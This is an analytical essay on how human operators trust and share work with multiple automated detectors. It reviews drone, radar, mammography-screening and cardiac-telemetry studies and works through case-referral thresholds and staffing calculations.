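Most experiments on trust in detectors give each participant only one detector. An operator who supervises ten has to decide how far to trust each of them. If one camera's software gives twice as many false alarms as each of the other nine, the operator should give its alerts less weight and treat the others as before. Researchers call this *component-specific trust*, in which the operator judges each detector on its own record. With *system-wide trust*, the operator applies a single judgement to all the detectors, so errors by one lower trust in the rest.

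System-wide trust, in which an operator trusts all the detectors equally, wastes checks on the reliable ones. Suppose four drones each send 25 photographs, and the operator has time to check 25 in total. The software on three of the drones is always right, and the software on the fourth is right 70% of the time. Checking every photograph from the fourth drone would find all seven or eight errors. An operator who trusted all four drones equally would spread the checks evenly and find about two errors, and would need to check all 100 photographs to find the rest.

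At work, operators also have to learn each detector's record, and misses take much longer to notice than false alarms. In the staffing example, a feed with a 2% false-alarm rate produces about 33 alerts in an eight-hour shift and one with a 1% rate about 17, so the operator would soon know which is noisier. But each feed has a target only once every five hours. A detector that misses 5% of targets therefore misses one every 100 hours, one that misses 25% misses one every 20 hours, and the operator learns of a miss only if someone discovers it. With so little evidence about each detector, operators can reasonably judge similar ones partly by their combined record.

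### One bad gauge among eight

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people watch two gauges during a simulated drone flight while also doing a tracking task. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to merge their experience of both aids into one estimate for the whole system rather than judge each aid separately.

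Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) point out in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* that experiments with only two gauges were limited because the less reliable aid made up half of the system. Rice and Geels therefore used four gauges, with three perfect aids and one imperfect one, and Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark used eight. If one aid is right 70% of the time and the others are always right, average reliability is 85% with two gauges, 92.5% with four and 96% with eight. In the eight-gauge system, the imperfect aid still affected how participants used the seven perfect ones, although people who simply averaged reliability would hardly have lowered their trust.

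*Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) reports that false alarms from the unreliable aid spread more distrust to the reliable aids than misses did. The false alarms affected both how people responded to the reliable aids' alerts and how far they relied on the absence of an alert. This fits the evidence from single detectors, where false alarms also tended to undermine both.

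In a flight simulation by Bean, Rice and Keller, people based their trust on the system as a whole rather than on each aid, which made them perform worse with all the aids, including the reliable ones. An organisation deciding whether to keep its worst detector should therefore consider how it affects operators' performance with the other detectors, as well as its own errors.

Rice and colleagues also found the effect in two surveys. In the first, they asked 94 people to imagine a flight, and some of them to imagine that the oxygen masks dropped by mistake. Those people trusted the masks less, and they also had less trust in other devices on the aircraft, such as the autopilot and landing gear. The second survey, of 120 people, had a similar result for a rental car with a faulty low-fuel light. But the participants knew nothing else about the aircraft or the car, and a broken device can indicate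 poor maintenance, so some loss of trust in the other devices was sensible.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which people used several algorithms for different prediction tasks. When one algorithm performed badly, people became less willing to use unrelated ones, a change that poor maintenance would not explain.

### What helps people tell detectors apart

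In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) tested whether it helps to tell operators how reliable each detector is. They used four gauges with aids that were right 70% or 100% of the time. Information and feedback about the aids improved overall performance, but people still largely treated the aids as a unit when deciding whether to agree with them.

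Making the machines look different did not prevent system-wide trust either. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, describe an experiment by Kluck and colleagues with four drones. The drones differed in colour, size and wing shape for half of the participants, but system-wide trust appeared in both groups.

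Lopez and colleagues tried voices instead, in a simulated smart home where 82 students could adjust the lights in four rooms by hand or leave them to the automation. The automation worked perfectly at first, then its reliability in the living room fell to 60%. Half of the students heard one voice assistant for the whole house, and half heard a different one for each room. Trust in the living-room automation fell in both groups, from 45 to 24 out of 100 with four voices and from 47 to 21 with one. Trust in the automation in the other rooms stayed roughly the same with four voices but rose from about 46 to 65 with one.

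Lopez and colleagues interpret the one-voice result as system-wide trust, because a fault in one room coincided with changed ratings for all of them. But the students clearly did not judge all the rooms alike. They rated the bad automation 21 and the good automation 65, and distinguished between the rooms better than the four-voice group did. The rise in ratings may simply reflect longer experience with automation that worked, which the study cannot rule out because no group had four reliable rooms throughout. The number of voices also had no significant effect on how often students used the automation, so the study is weak evidence for giving detectors separate voices in a control room.

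Practice may help more. In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. People's trust in one subsystem could change without affecting their trust in the others. Lopez and colleagues note that this research lasted several days, whereas most participants in later studies were students with less than an hour's experience. They also suggest people need enough time and freedom to treat each component separately. If so, experienced operators may do better than the students, but perhaps only while they aren't overloaded.

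### Four drones, one of them inaccurate

Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, tested the effect in a job closer to detector supervision. Participants supervised four simulated drones that flew to targets on their own, while software labelled each target as enemy or friendly. Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, gives more detail on the design. The 161 students could accept each label or first look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. Some students had four drones that were always right, while the rest had one that was right only 70% of the time. Some students in each group knew every drone's accuracy beforehand and got feedback after each answer.

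Students who had an inaccurate drone but no information about it trusted and checked all four drones about equally. Students given the information rated the inaccurate drone lower than the others, which is the more suitable strategy. However, Walliser and colleagues report that an inaccurate drone made informed students trust the three perfect ones less. These students also checked more often, spent longer on their checks and were less accurate. Checking a perfect detector can introduce errors but can't correct any.

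Du and colleagues say this experiment showed that knowing the drones' accuracy led to a better strategy and better performance. Shaw's account supports the claim about strategy much more than the claim about performance. Informed students with an inaccurate drone performed slightly better than uninformed ones, but the pattern across the four drones was similar, and Shaw concludes that the improvement in trust "didn't translate to better performance outcomes". The experiment is poor evidence that accuracy figures improve operators' decisions. It also can't separate the effect of the figures from that of the feedback, because the same students received both.

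Software supervisors can have the same problem. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) tested AI models that could check a partner's work at a price. After one partner failed, some models also began to check other partners more, which would raise costs throughout a system. The samples were small, with ten runs or fewer per condition.

### One agent for four robots

Chen, Barnes and Kenny (2011), in *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control*, also studied people in charge of four machines, in this case ground robots. One program, RoboLeader, coordinated the robots and proposed new routes when the situation changed. Forty people decided on the routes while searching video for insurgents, watching gauges and answering spoken questions. The experiment did not test trust in several detectors. Chen and Barnes give a fuller account in the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's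 *Autonomous Systems* (2013).

Each participant used one of four versions of RoboLeader, which were prone to either false alarms or misses and had a nominal reliability of 60% or 90%. The versions prone to false alarms proposed a route for each of the five events that required one, plus four unnecessary routes at 60% reliability or one at 90%. The versions prone to misses handled two of ten events at 60% and eight of ten at 90%. Two out of ten is a hit rate of 20%, so the 60% presumably includes occasions when RoboLeader correctly proposed nothing.

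Averaged over both levels of reliability, the results were:

| | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary route changes made | 97% | 71% |
| Insurgents found | 84% | 59% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 20% | 35% |

People with a miss-prone version had to keep scanning the map for events, which probably explains why they knew more about the situation but found fewer insurgents. False alarms did little harm, perhaps because real events had an icon on the map, so people could spot an unnecessary proposal at a glance. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because people with miss-prone versions had twice as many real events to deal with.

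When RoboLeader handled eight of the ten events, people made 76% of the necessary changes. If they accepted nearly all its proposals, they must have found almost none of the two events it missed. When RoboLeader handled only two events, people made 66% of the changes, so they found more than half of the other eight themselves. This looks like complacency, although the researchers had told both groups that RoboLeader tended to miss events.

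In a separate experiment with 30 people, even those helped by a perfect RoboLeader found fewer targets with eight robots than with four, despite having twice as many cameras. They found 77% of the targets with four robots and 63% with eight, while those without RoboLeader found 75% and 61%.

### When detectors fail together

An error in RoboLeader's planning could affect any of the four robots. Separate detectors can also fail together, as when bad weather raises the false-alarm rate on all ten feeds in the staffing example. Ten copies of a program were trained on the same images, so if those included no plastic knives, all ten may miss one. Products from different companies can have the same gap if their developers used the same images. Two programs that look for guns and explosives in the same X-ray image will both perform worse if the scanner is faulty.

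Whether system-wide trust is a mistake depends on how much the detectors have in common. Suppose each of ten detectors is faulty 1% of the time. If the faults are independent, finding one faulty detector doesn't change the chance that any other is faulty. But if half of each detector's faulty time comes from problems that affect all ten, finding one faulty detector raises that chance from 1% to about 50%. The operator should then distrust all of them, at least until checking a second detector shows whether the problem is shared. Shaw similarly argues that component-specific trust may be more accurate only if the systems differ.

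Shared faults also change the workload. Take the operator with 10 feeds, each producing 4.2 alerts an hour that take a minute each to handle. Suppose a fault raises a feed's output to 12 alerts an hour, and the operator works 2,000 hours a year. The table compares completely independent faults with faults that always affect all ten feeds:

| Faulty feeds at one time | Alerts per hour | Utilisation | Hours a year, independent faults | Hours a year, shared faults |
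|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 70% | 1,809 | 1,980 |
| 1 | 50 | 83% | 183 | 0 |
| 2 | 58 | 96% | 8 | 0 |
| 3 to 9 | 65 to 112 | 109% to 187% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 120 | 200% | practically 0 | 20 |

Both columns have the same average, about 43 alerts an hour, so a staffing plan based on averages would be identical for both. But alerts arrive faster than the operator can handle them for about 14 minutes a year with independent faults, and for 20 hours a year with shared faults.

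The extra work from a surge also continues after the fault is fixed. During a shared fault, the backlog grows by 60 alerts an hour, so 120 alerts are waiting after two hours. Once the fault is fixed, new alerts take up 42 minutes of every hour. The operator has 18 minutes left for the backlog and needs nearly seven hours, most of a shift, to clear it. A second operator helping full-time would cut that to about an hour and a half, so an organisation with shared faults may benefit more from having people on call than from assigning fewer feeds to each operator.

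The operator could instead dismiss the whole surge as a malfunction. More than 98% of the alerts would indeed be false, but if the fault leaves the hit rate unchanged, about two an hour would still be true. A real emergency can also set off many detectors. An intruder who walks past six cameras may trigger six alerts within a few minutes, and an operator who has just seen a surge of false alerts could easily mistake these for more of them. The timing of the alerts may help the operator tell the difference, since an intruder reaches the cameras one after another, while rain affects them all at about the same time.

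Detectors can also miss the same intruders. Suppose an intruder passes three cameras, each with a detector that misses 5% of intruders. If the misses are independent, all three detectors miss the intruder about once in 8,000 cases (0.05³). If every miss happens because the intruder wears something that was absent from the training images, all three detectors miss the same one in 20 intruders. The second and third cameras then add no protection unless the operator watches the pictures.

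## Which cases should go to the operator?

No operator can check every image for targets a detector has missed, so an organisation has to decide which cases a person sees. Software usually closes the cases with very high or very low scores and sends the doubtful ones to the operator. Trials in breast screening suggest that using scores can safely cut much of the human work, at least while a person still looks at every image. If nobody looks at the low-scoring cases, a target that the detector mistakenly gives a very low score goes unnoticed.

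### Two thresholds

A detector with one threshold either raises an alert or does not. With two thresholds, the software clears cases below the lower one as harmless, treats cases above the upper one as targets, and refers the rest to the operator. At an airport, a bag treated as a target could go straight to a search without a screener viewing its image.

Murić and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, work out where to set the thresholds when the operator has time for only a fixed number of reviews. Suppose the detector gives each of ten cases a 10% chance of being a target. If the software calls them all harmless, it will make one mistake on average, which a reviewer who never errs would prevent by checking all ten. Ten reviews would prevent an average of five mistakes if the cases were marked 50%, and a tenth of a mistake if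 they were marked 1%. If all mistakes are equally bad, the operator should therefore start with the cases closest to 50% and work outward in both directions until time runs out, with each extra review preventing less than the one before.

The right thresholds depend on what the organisation wants to maximise. Murić and Minton's main formula counts only the targets found, with no penalty for false alarms, so maximising it alone would mean the software calls every case a target and refers none to the operator. They avoid this in their simulations by never setting the upper threshold below 50%, and they note that the formula can count all correct decisions instead.

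Software that refers some cases to a person can do better than either the software or the person alone. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* describes a retrospective study of mammograms in which software alone found 84.6% of cancers and the average radiologist found 87.2%. When the software cleared the images that looked normal and helped radiologists with the rest, they found 89.8% and raised fewer false alarms than either did alone.

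Murić and Minton assume that the stated probabilities are correct and that reviewers never make mistakes. In practice reviewers do make mistakes, and probably make more when they have more cases to review. A rule for choosing cases should account for this.

### What one referral saves

Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, propose a method in which the operator's accuracy depends on the load, meaning the number of cases the operator gets in a fixed time. It has four steps:

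1. Measure operators' hit rate and false-alarm rate at several loads.
2. For each case and each load, calculate how much the expected loss falls if the operator decides the case instead of the software. This is the *referral index*.
3. At each load, rank the cases by their index and add up the highest ones, as many as the load allows.
4. Choose the load with the largest total, and refer those cases.

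In their experiments, a false alarm lost 8 points, a miss lost 12 and a correct decision lost nothing. Take an operator with a hit rate of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 4.6%, and a case with a 40% chance of being a target:

- expected loss if the software says "target": 0.6 × 8 = 4.8
- expected loss if the software says "harmless": 0.4 × 12 = 4.8
- expected loss if the operator decides: 0.6 × 0.046 × 8 + 0.4 × 0.13 × 12 ≈ 0.84
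- referral index: 4.8 − 0.84 ≈ 3.96

Referral doesn't always help. If the software calls a 2% case harmless, the expected loss is only 0.02 × 12 = 0.24 points. The operator's expected loss is about 0.39, because the operator is more likely to raise a false alarm on such a case than to catch a target. Here is the same calculation for five cases:

| Chance of a target | Expected loss, software | Expected loss, operator | Referral index |
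|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.24 | 0.39 | −0.15 |
| 10% | 1.20 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| 40% | 4.80 | 0.84 | 3.96 |
| 70% | 2.40 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.44 | −0.64 |

The index is positive between about 3.4% and 83%. These are this operator's two thresholds, and they follow from the points and the operator's error rates. The index is highest at 40%, not 50%, because a miss is worse than a false alarm. In an earlier paper, *Decision Referrals in Human-Automation Teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan show that referring the cases nearest 50% is best when both errors are equally bad, targets and harmless cases are equally common, and the operator makes the best possible use of what they see.

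The lower threshold falls quickly as misses become more serious. At that threshold, the odds of a target equal:

(false-alarm rate × loss from a false alarm) / (hit rate × loss from a miss)

If missing a bomb were 1,000 times as bad as a needless search, the same operator should review every bag with more than about a 1 in 19,000 chance of containing one. Hardly any detector could rule out a bomb with that much confidence for many bags. The operator would then have far more bags worth reviewing than time to review them, so ranking the bags would matter more than setting thresholds.

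The calculation assumes that the operator has the same hit rate on every case, whatever its score. This is questionable if the same cases are hard for both the operator and the software, such as a bomb obscured by a laptop. If the operator found only 60% of the targets among doubtful cases, referring the 40% case would save 2.66 points instead of 3.96. An organisation should therefore measure operators' hit rate on the cases it refers to them, because it may be lower than their average.

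### How many cases to refer

To see how the load affects the choice, suppose that an operator has two minutes for a batch of 30 cases and needs 12 seconds for each. The operator can finish ten. If more arrive, the operator picks ten at random and the software decides the others by tossing a coin, much as it did in the experiments. Six of the 30 cases have a 40% chance of being a target, six have 20% and 18 have 5%. If the software decided all of them, the expected loss would be 54 points. Referral would save this much:

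| Cases referred | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Points saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 87% | 4.6% | 23.7 |
| 9 | 87% | 4.6% | 29.1 |
| 10 | 87% | 4.6% | 30.9 |
| 12 | 81% | 12% | 26.7 |
| 15 | 75% | 20% | 15.8 |

The best number of cases to send the operator is ten. With 12, the operator finishes no more cases than with ten, and a coin flip may decide one of the 40% cases that the operator would otherwise have judged. Sending 15 saves less than sending six, even though the operator works the whole time.

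The best number of cases to refer varies from batch to batch, because some batches have more doubtful cases. In simulations with batches of 20, Kaza and colleagues found that their method reduced the expected loss by at least 15% compared with referring cases at random. A simpler version, which always referred the same number of cases and used the index only to choose which ones, did almost as well. A fixed number suits a control room because sudden changes in load can themselves strain an operator.

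### The radar experiments

Kaza and colleagues then tested the method on people. Participants classified objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or non-hostile. They clicked an object to see details such as its speed, altitude and origin, then used a decision tree to classify it. Even someone who followed the tree perfectly would have a hit rate of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 4.6%, because some hostile objects looked harmless and some harmless ones looked hostile. Participants took about 9 to 15 seconds per object.

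The first experiment measured how accuracy changed with load. Twenty-eight people each did 24 two-minute rounds with 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects, and the researchers used data from 18 of them. Hit rates fell and false-alarm rates rose at the higher loads.

The second experiment had 15 new participants, 14 of whom provided valid data. Each batch had 30 objects, and the software classified those it didn't refer with a simpler tree, which had a hit rate of 81% and a false-alarm rate of 18%. The software referred seven objects at random in half of the rounds and used the referral index in the other half, when it rarely referred more than nine. Total losses were significantly lower with the index, although participants received about the same number of objects over the session (84 with random referral and between 70 and 100 with the index). The reported statistics imply that all 14 had a lower average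 loss with the index.

However, the software itself classified about three-quarters of the objects in each round, so the total loss depended heavily on which objects it kept, and differences between participants could hardly reverse the result. Random referral is also a weak baseline that few organisations would use. The experiment didn't compare the index with the obvious alternative of referring a fixed number of the most doubtful cases. It is good evidence that the choice of cases matters, but it doesn't show that adjusting the number of cases to each batch is worth the extra effort.

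Running out of time could explain much of the decline in the first experiment. When time ran out, the software classified the unfinished objects at random and counted these answers as the participant's. Someone who followed the tree perfectly but finished only ten of 15 objects would get a hit rate of about 75%, even though their judgement had not declined. Kaza and colleagues found that a model of this kind matched the measured rates to within about 10 percentage points. It is therefore unclear how much worse people judged the objects they did finish.

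A working system would have no reason to decide the unfinished objects by coin toss. If the software had used its own tree for those five objects, the combined hit rate at a load of 15 would have been about 85%, with a false-alarm rate of 9% instead of 20%. Referring too many cases would then have hurt performance much less.

The researchers also excluded everyone who completed less than 55% of their objects, which in the first experiment meant just under six objects per two-minute round. This removed ten of that experiment's 28 people. Excluding the slowest people makes the remaining group look better at high loads than a typical group would, whereas the coin tosses make it look worse. An employer can't exclude a third of its operators so easily, and would need to know how many cases the slower ones can handle.

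### Breast screening with one reader or two

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in Sweden is a much larger test of using scores to allocate human work. In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, software scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scored 8 or above. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, whereas the two-threshold rule lets the software close some cases alone.

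Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report the detection and workload results. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, add the final results on *interval cancers*. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives their number:

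| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found by screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group's radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and they recalled almost the same number of healthy women. Counting only readings, the same staff could screen about 1.8 times as many women. This is some of the best evidence that a detector's scores can let one person handle more cases without making detection worse.

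The evidence on interval cancers is weaker than the phrase "fewer missed cancer cases" in the university's summary suggests. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more, so the trial met its goal of showing that the AI group was not much worse.

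Screening in the AI group found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years, so most of the additional cancers probably would not have caused symptoms in that time. The software may have helped radiologists find dangerous cancers early, or some of these cancers might never have become dangerous. Reassuringly, most were small invasive tumours, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. Later screening rounds should make it clearer whether the additional cancers were dangerous.

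The scores were good at separating the women who needed a second reading from those who didn't. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, give a breakdown for roughly the first 40,000 women in the AI group:

| Score | Mammograms | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
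| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The second radiologist read the 7% of mammograms that contained 85% of the cancers found. The researchers also hoped to weaken the low-prevalence effect by telling radiologists which mammograms were most likely to show cancer. The trial can't show how much this helped, because the scores, the marks and the new division of work were all introduced together.

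Nobody timed the readings, so the exact amount of time the hospital saved is unknown. At 50 mammograms an hour, the reduction in readings among the first 80,000 women in the trial would have saved about 740 hours. High-scoring images with several marks may take longer than average to read, so the real saving could be smaller.

An airport where one screener looks at each bag shouldn't expect the same gain. Dropping the second reader for every woman would have saved about half of the readings, so the 44% is close to the most a hospital could save without leaving some images unread. The scores made that saving possible without apparent harm. The airport has no second reader to drop, so it can save work only by spending less time on each bag or leaving some bags unseen.

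The results may also differ at other hospitals. All the MASAI readings took place at one Swedish unit with mostly experienced radiologists and one brand of software. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, compares the trial with two others that used AI differently. Replacing one of two radiologists with AI increased the number of cancers found by 4%, and adding AI support to a single radiologist in Korea increased it by 13.8%. A British study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings*, modelled the use of AI as the second reader for some women. This arrangement would have saved 44% of the work and missed one cancer that routine double reading found. Another version would have saved 37% and missed none.

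### Misses that nobody sees

A Spanish trial went further than MASAI by letting the software close cases. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), researchers applied two procedures to the same 31,301 women. In the first, two radiologists read every image independently, as is standard. In the second, the software classified low-risk images as normal and two radiologists read only the rest, with AI support. The second procedure reduced the radiologists' workload by 64% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. However, recalls rose by about 15%, more than the limit the researchers had set.

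Radiologists also read every image in the standard procedure, so they could have caught a cancer in an image the software had cleared. Outside the trial, nobody would look at that image. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* quotes Elías-Cabot and colleagues, who ran the trial, as saying that such a system would need automated image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the AI's performance.

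A high negative predictive value does not show that closing cases is safe. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Milch and colleagues studied software that rated 58% of ordinary mammograms as low risk, with a negative predictive value of roughly 99.8–99.9%. But Imaging Technology News (2025) reports that 94% of the cancers were in the other mammograms, which leaves 6% among those rated low risk. The negative predictive value is high despite these missed cancers because cancer is rare.

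The 6% loss would add to the cancers that radiologists miss in the referred images. The radiologists in that study found 88.6% of the cancers on their own. If they found the same share in the referred images, the total would drop to 83%. To keep the total at 88.6%, they would have to find about 94% of the cancers in the referred images. That may be possible if they have more time for each image and know that cancer is more common among them, but an organisation would have to test it.

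Confident misses may also be concentrated in certain groups. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Study Reveals Key Traits of Breast Cancers Often Missed by AI Tools* describes research in which software failed to mark 154 of 1,097 cancers in the right place. The missed cancers were more likely to be small and to occur in younger patients. If a hospital closed cases based on such software's results, younger women could be harmed more than the average figures suggest.

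No two-threshold rule can solve this problem by itself, because it refers only cases with middling scores. If an unfamiliar weapon scores as low as an umbrella, its referral index will be negative too. Lowering the threshold a little won't help if the score is close to zero. Errors in the stated probabilities can have the same effect on familiar targets. If cases marked 2% really have a 10% chance of being targets, each one that the software closes loses 0.71 points that a review would have saved.

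When a detector wrongly gives a bag a high score, the airport soon finds out, because a searcher opens the bag and finds something harmless, such as a hairdryer. To find misses among closed cases, someone has to audit them, and a random audit needs a large sample. Radiologists in MASAI found one cancer per 5,000 mammograms with scores of 1 to 7. At that rate, if software closed these cases and a radiologist checked 1,000 of them at random, there would be about an 80% chance of finding no cancers. Checking the cases just below the lower threshold would probably find more targets per hour, but it would not find the targets with the lowest scores.

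Having a person look at every low-scoring case is safer than having nobody look, but it isn't complete protection. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), reporting on research by Taib and colleagues into how radiologists search images, warns that radiologists' normal search can be suppressed when the software flags nothing. The single reader in a MASAI-type system sees a low score beside each of thousands of normal images, which gives the reader a reason to hurry.

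### When the operator is busy with something else

Kaza and colleagues measured load as the number of cases they gave each participant, who had no other duties. At work, an operator with only five cases may be overloaded because of an emergency elsewhere. A referral system that ignores the operator's other duties will keep sending cases that the operator has no time to judge.

Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose estimating a submarine operator's workload from data the vessel already records, because they consider sensors on the operator's body impractical on a submarine. The operator would monitor security alerts from a network of nearly a thousand nodes while also tracking other vessels and planning the use of weapons. More than 15 tracked contacts, three or more manoeuvres in the past hour, or a torpedo in the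 water, for example, would each count as high load.

The software would then decide how much of the sailor's time to give each alert. It could handle and log the alert itself, ask the sailor to check one step of the AI's reasoning, ask for a full review, or pass the alert to experts on shore if the submarine can communicate. As the estimated load rises, an alert would have to be more serious to reach the sailor.

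This agrees with the referral index, which falls when the operator becomes less accurate. In the batch example, the operator should see cases with a 3.4% to 83% chance of being a target when there is time to finish them. With the error rates at a load of 15, that range shrinks to 15% to 68%. The software would then close a case with a 10% chance of being a target, which it would have referred if the operator were less busy. That may be the best available choice, but the organisation is accepting more misses because the operator is busy, and adding a second operator might be better.

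An attacker could also exploit the rule by striking when the crew is busiest. Conklin and colleagues try to prevent this by estimating the risk of an attack separately from the load. When the submarine is communicating with the outside world, an attacker has a way in, so the software would lower its threshold for referring alerts. If the crew is busy at the same time, this conflicts with the adjustment for load. The outcome would then depend on the importance of the alert and whether experts on shore are available, but the proposal gives no exact rule. It is also inconsistent about alert volume, which it lists in one place as an input to the load estimate and describes in another as something an attacker might influence.

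Conklin and colleagues recognise that if a system handles more alerts itself, sailors could get into the habit of approving the rest without thinking. They therefore propose recording every alert the software handles alone, and regularly requiring sailors to review some alerts it would otherwise have handled.

None of this has been tested with operators. Conklin and colleagues call the link between the vessel's data and the quality of human review a hypothesis, and say their rules for estimating load still need calibration. A simple first experiment would give crews the same alerts in quiet and busy simulated conditions and compare their hit rates. If the rates hardly differed, there would be little reason to adjust referrals based on the vessel's data.

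## What do working hospitals, airports and security centres show?

Some hospitals give each watcher as many heart patients as the slowest group in the telemetry trial had, or twice as many, and at some airports three people judge the bags from five lanes. These arrangements seem to work because software or other staff do part of the job, and because a slightly late answer often does no harm. They are weaker evidence about the limit itself, because hardly any organisation has compared different loads and few have followed up what their operators missed, as the Swedish breast-screening trial did.

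### Forty-eight patients per technician

In 2014, Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, opened an off-site unit where technicians watch the heart traces of patients in several hospitals. Each technician had up to 48 patients. Hospital monitors raised alarms about the traces, and the technician decided whether to call the patient's nurse or, if a cardiac arrest seemed close, the hospital's emergency team. Cleveland Clinic's *Centralized Cardiac Telemetry Monitoring Slashes Alarm Fatigue, Saves Lives* gives these figures for the first 13 months:

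| | Number |
|---|---|
| Patients monitored | 99,048 |
| Notifications to wards | 410,534 |
| Patients for whom the emergency team was called out | 3,243 |
| Those whose heart rhythm or rate had changed in the hour before | 979 |
| Those for whom the technicians had noticed and told the ward | 772 |

The technicians gave an accurate warning for 79% of the patients whose traces had changed, but not for the other 207, or about one every two days. They also made about 1,000 notifications a day. *Feasibility and Usability of Patch-based Continuous Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring* reports that around 42% of these resulted from problems such as lead failure. Much of the work was therefore keeping patients connected to the detectors.

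Cleveland Clinic's *Off-Site Cardiac Telemetry Monitoring Honored for Care Delivery Innovation* emphasises a different number, a 93% survival rate, and compares it with a national figure of less than one in four. Technicians warned the emergency team directly about 105 patients, of whom 27 went into cardiac arrest, and the team revived 25 of those 27. But the 93% counts patients whose hearts started beating again, some of whom may have died later in hospital. The sample is also favourable because somebody had seen these arrests coming.

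The total number of cardiac arrests hardly changed, from 126 in the 13 months before the unit opened to 122 in the 13 months after. With counts this small, the underlying rate could have fallen or risen by as much as a quarter.

A load of 48 patients could be workable in Cleveland, though it was the worst load in the laboratory, partly because the two studies set different tests. Participants in the laboratory trial had to report ventricular fibrillation within 20 seconds. The Cleveland figures cover changes at any time in the hour before the emergency call. Someone who took a minute to report a slowing heart would have failed the laboratory test but could easily have passed the Cleveland one.

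The clinic also reduced the number of alarms. Doctors had to choose a reason for monitoring from a standard list, and the number of low-risk patients monitored each week fell by 15.5%. *Indication‐specific event rates among hospitalized patients undergoing continuous cardiac monitoring* (Cantillon, Burkle and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of low-risk patients with chest pain, in which monitoring produced 4.7 alarms an hour and changed the treatment of only 0.2% of patients. If each patient's monitor sounds that often, 48 patients produce an alarm every 16 seconds on average.

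Finally, the patients also had nurses looking after them on the wards, and lead technicians supervised the people at the screens. In Cleveland Clinic's *Advanced Technology and Innovative Staffing Push the Envelope in Cardiac Monitoring*, the unit's director, Daniel Cantillon, describes its work as "secondary monitoring". Nobody has tested which of these differences mattered most. The clinic also didn't compare 48 patients per technician with a lighter load, so the same technicians might have caught more than 79% of the changes with 24 patients each.

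### From 48 patients to nearly 100

The unit later increased each technician's load. In the interview, Cantillon says that about a dozen technicians monitor 1,100 to 1,200 patients at a time, or about 92 to 100 each. The clinic had developed an algorithm meant to let the same number of technicians monitor twice as many patients.

The algorithm gives each patient a risk score with three parts:

- how often patients monitored for the same reason get into trouble
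- how far the patient's heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and oxygen level have moved from that patient's own recent average
- the monitor's ordinary alarms, each weighted by how much it means clinically

When the score passes a threshold, the patient's tile on the screen turns red. The technician opens it, looks at the heart trace, recent trends and laboratory results, and decides whether to phone the ward. Cantillon says up to a third or even half of the patients with red tiles need some action, compared with less than 1% of traditional alarms.

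This comes closest, among the hospital records, to testing whether likelihood information lets one person supervise more feeds. However, the software uses most of that information itself. The technician sees a tile turn red, and this binary alarm has a much higher positive predictive value than the old ones. That fits the chemical-plant experiment in which a strict binary alarm did better than a graded one.

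Detection apparently didn't get much worse. The technicians accurately warned of 79% of events in the first 13 months and 84% some time later, and Cantillon reports about 80% with the new load. But this is one director's account of a system he helped to create, and the unit had meanwhile expanded from four hospitals to eleven, so the patients may have been quite different. Comparing technicians with and without the score, at both loads, would provide much stronger evidence.

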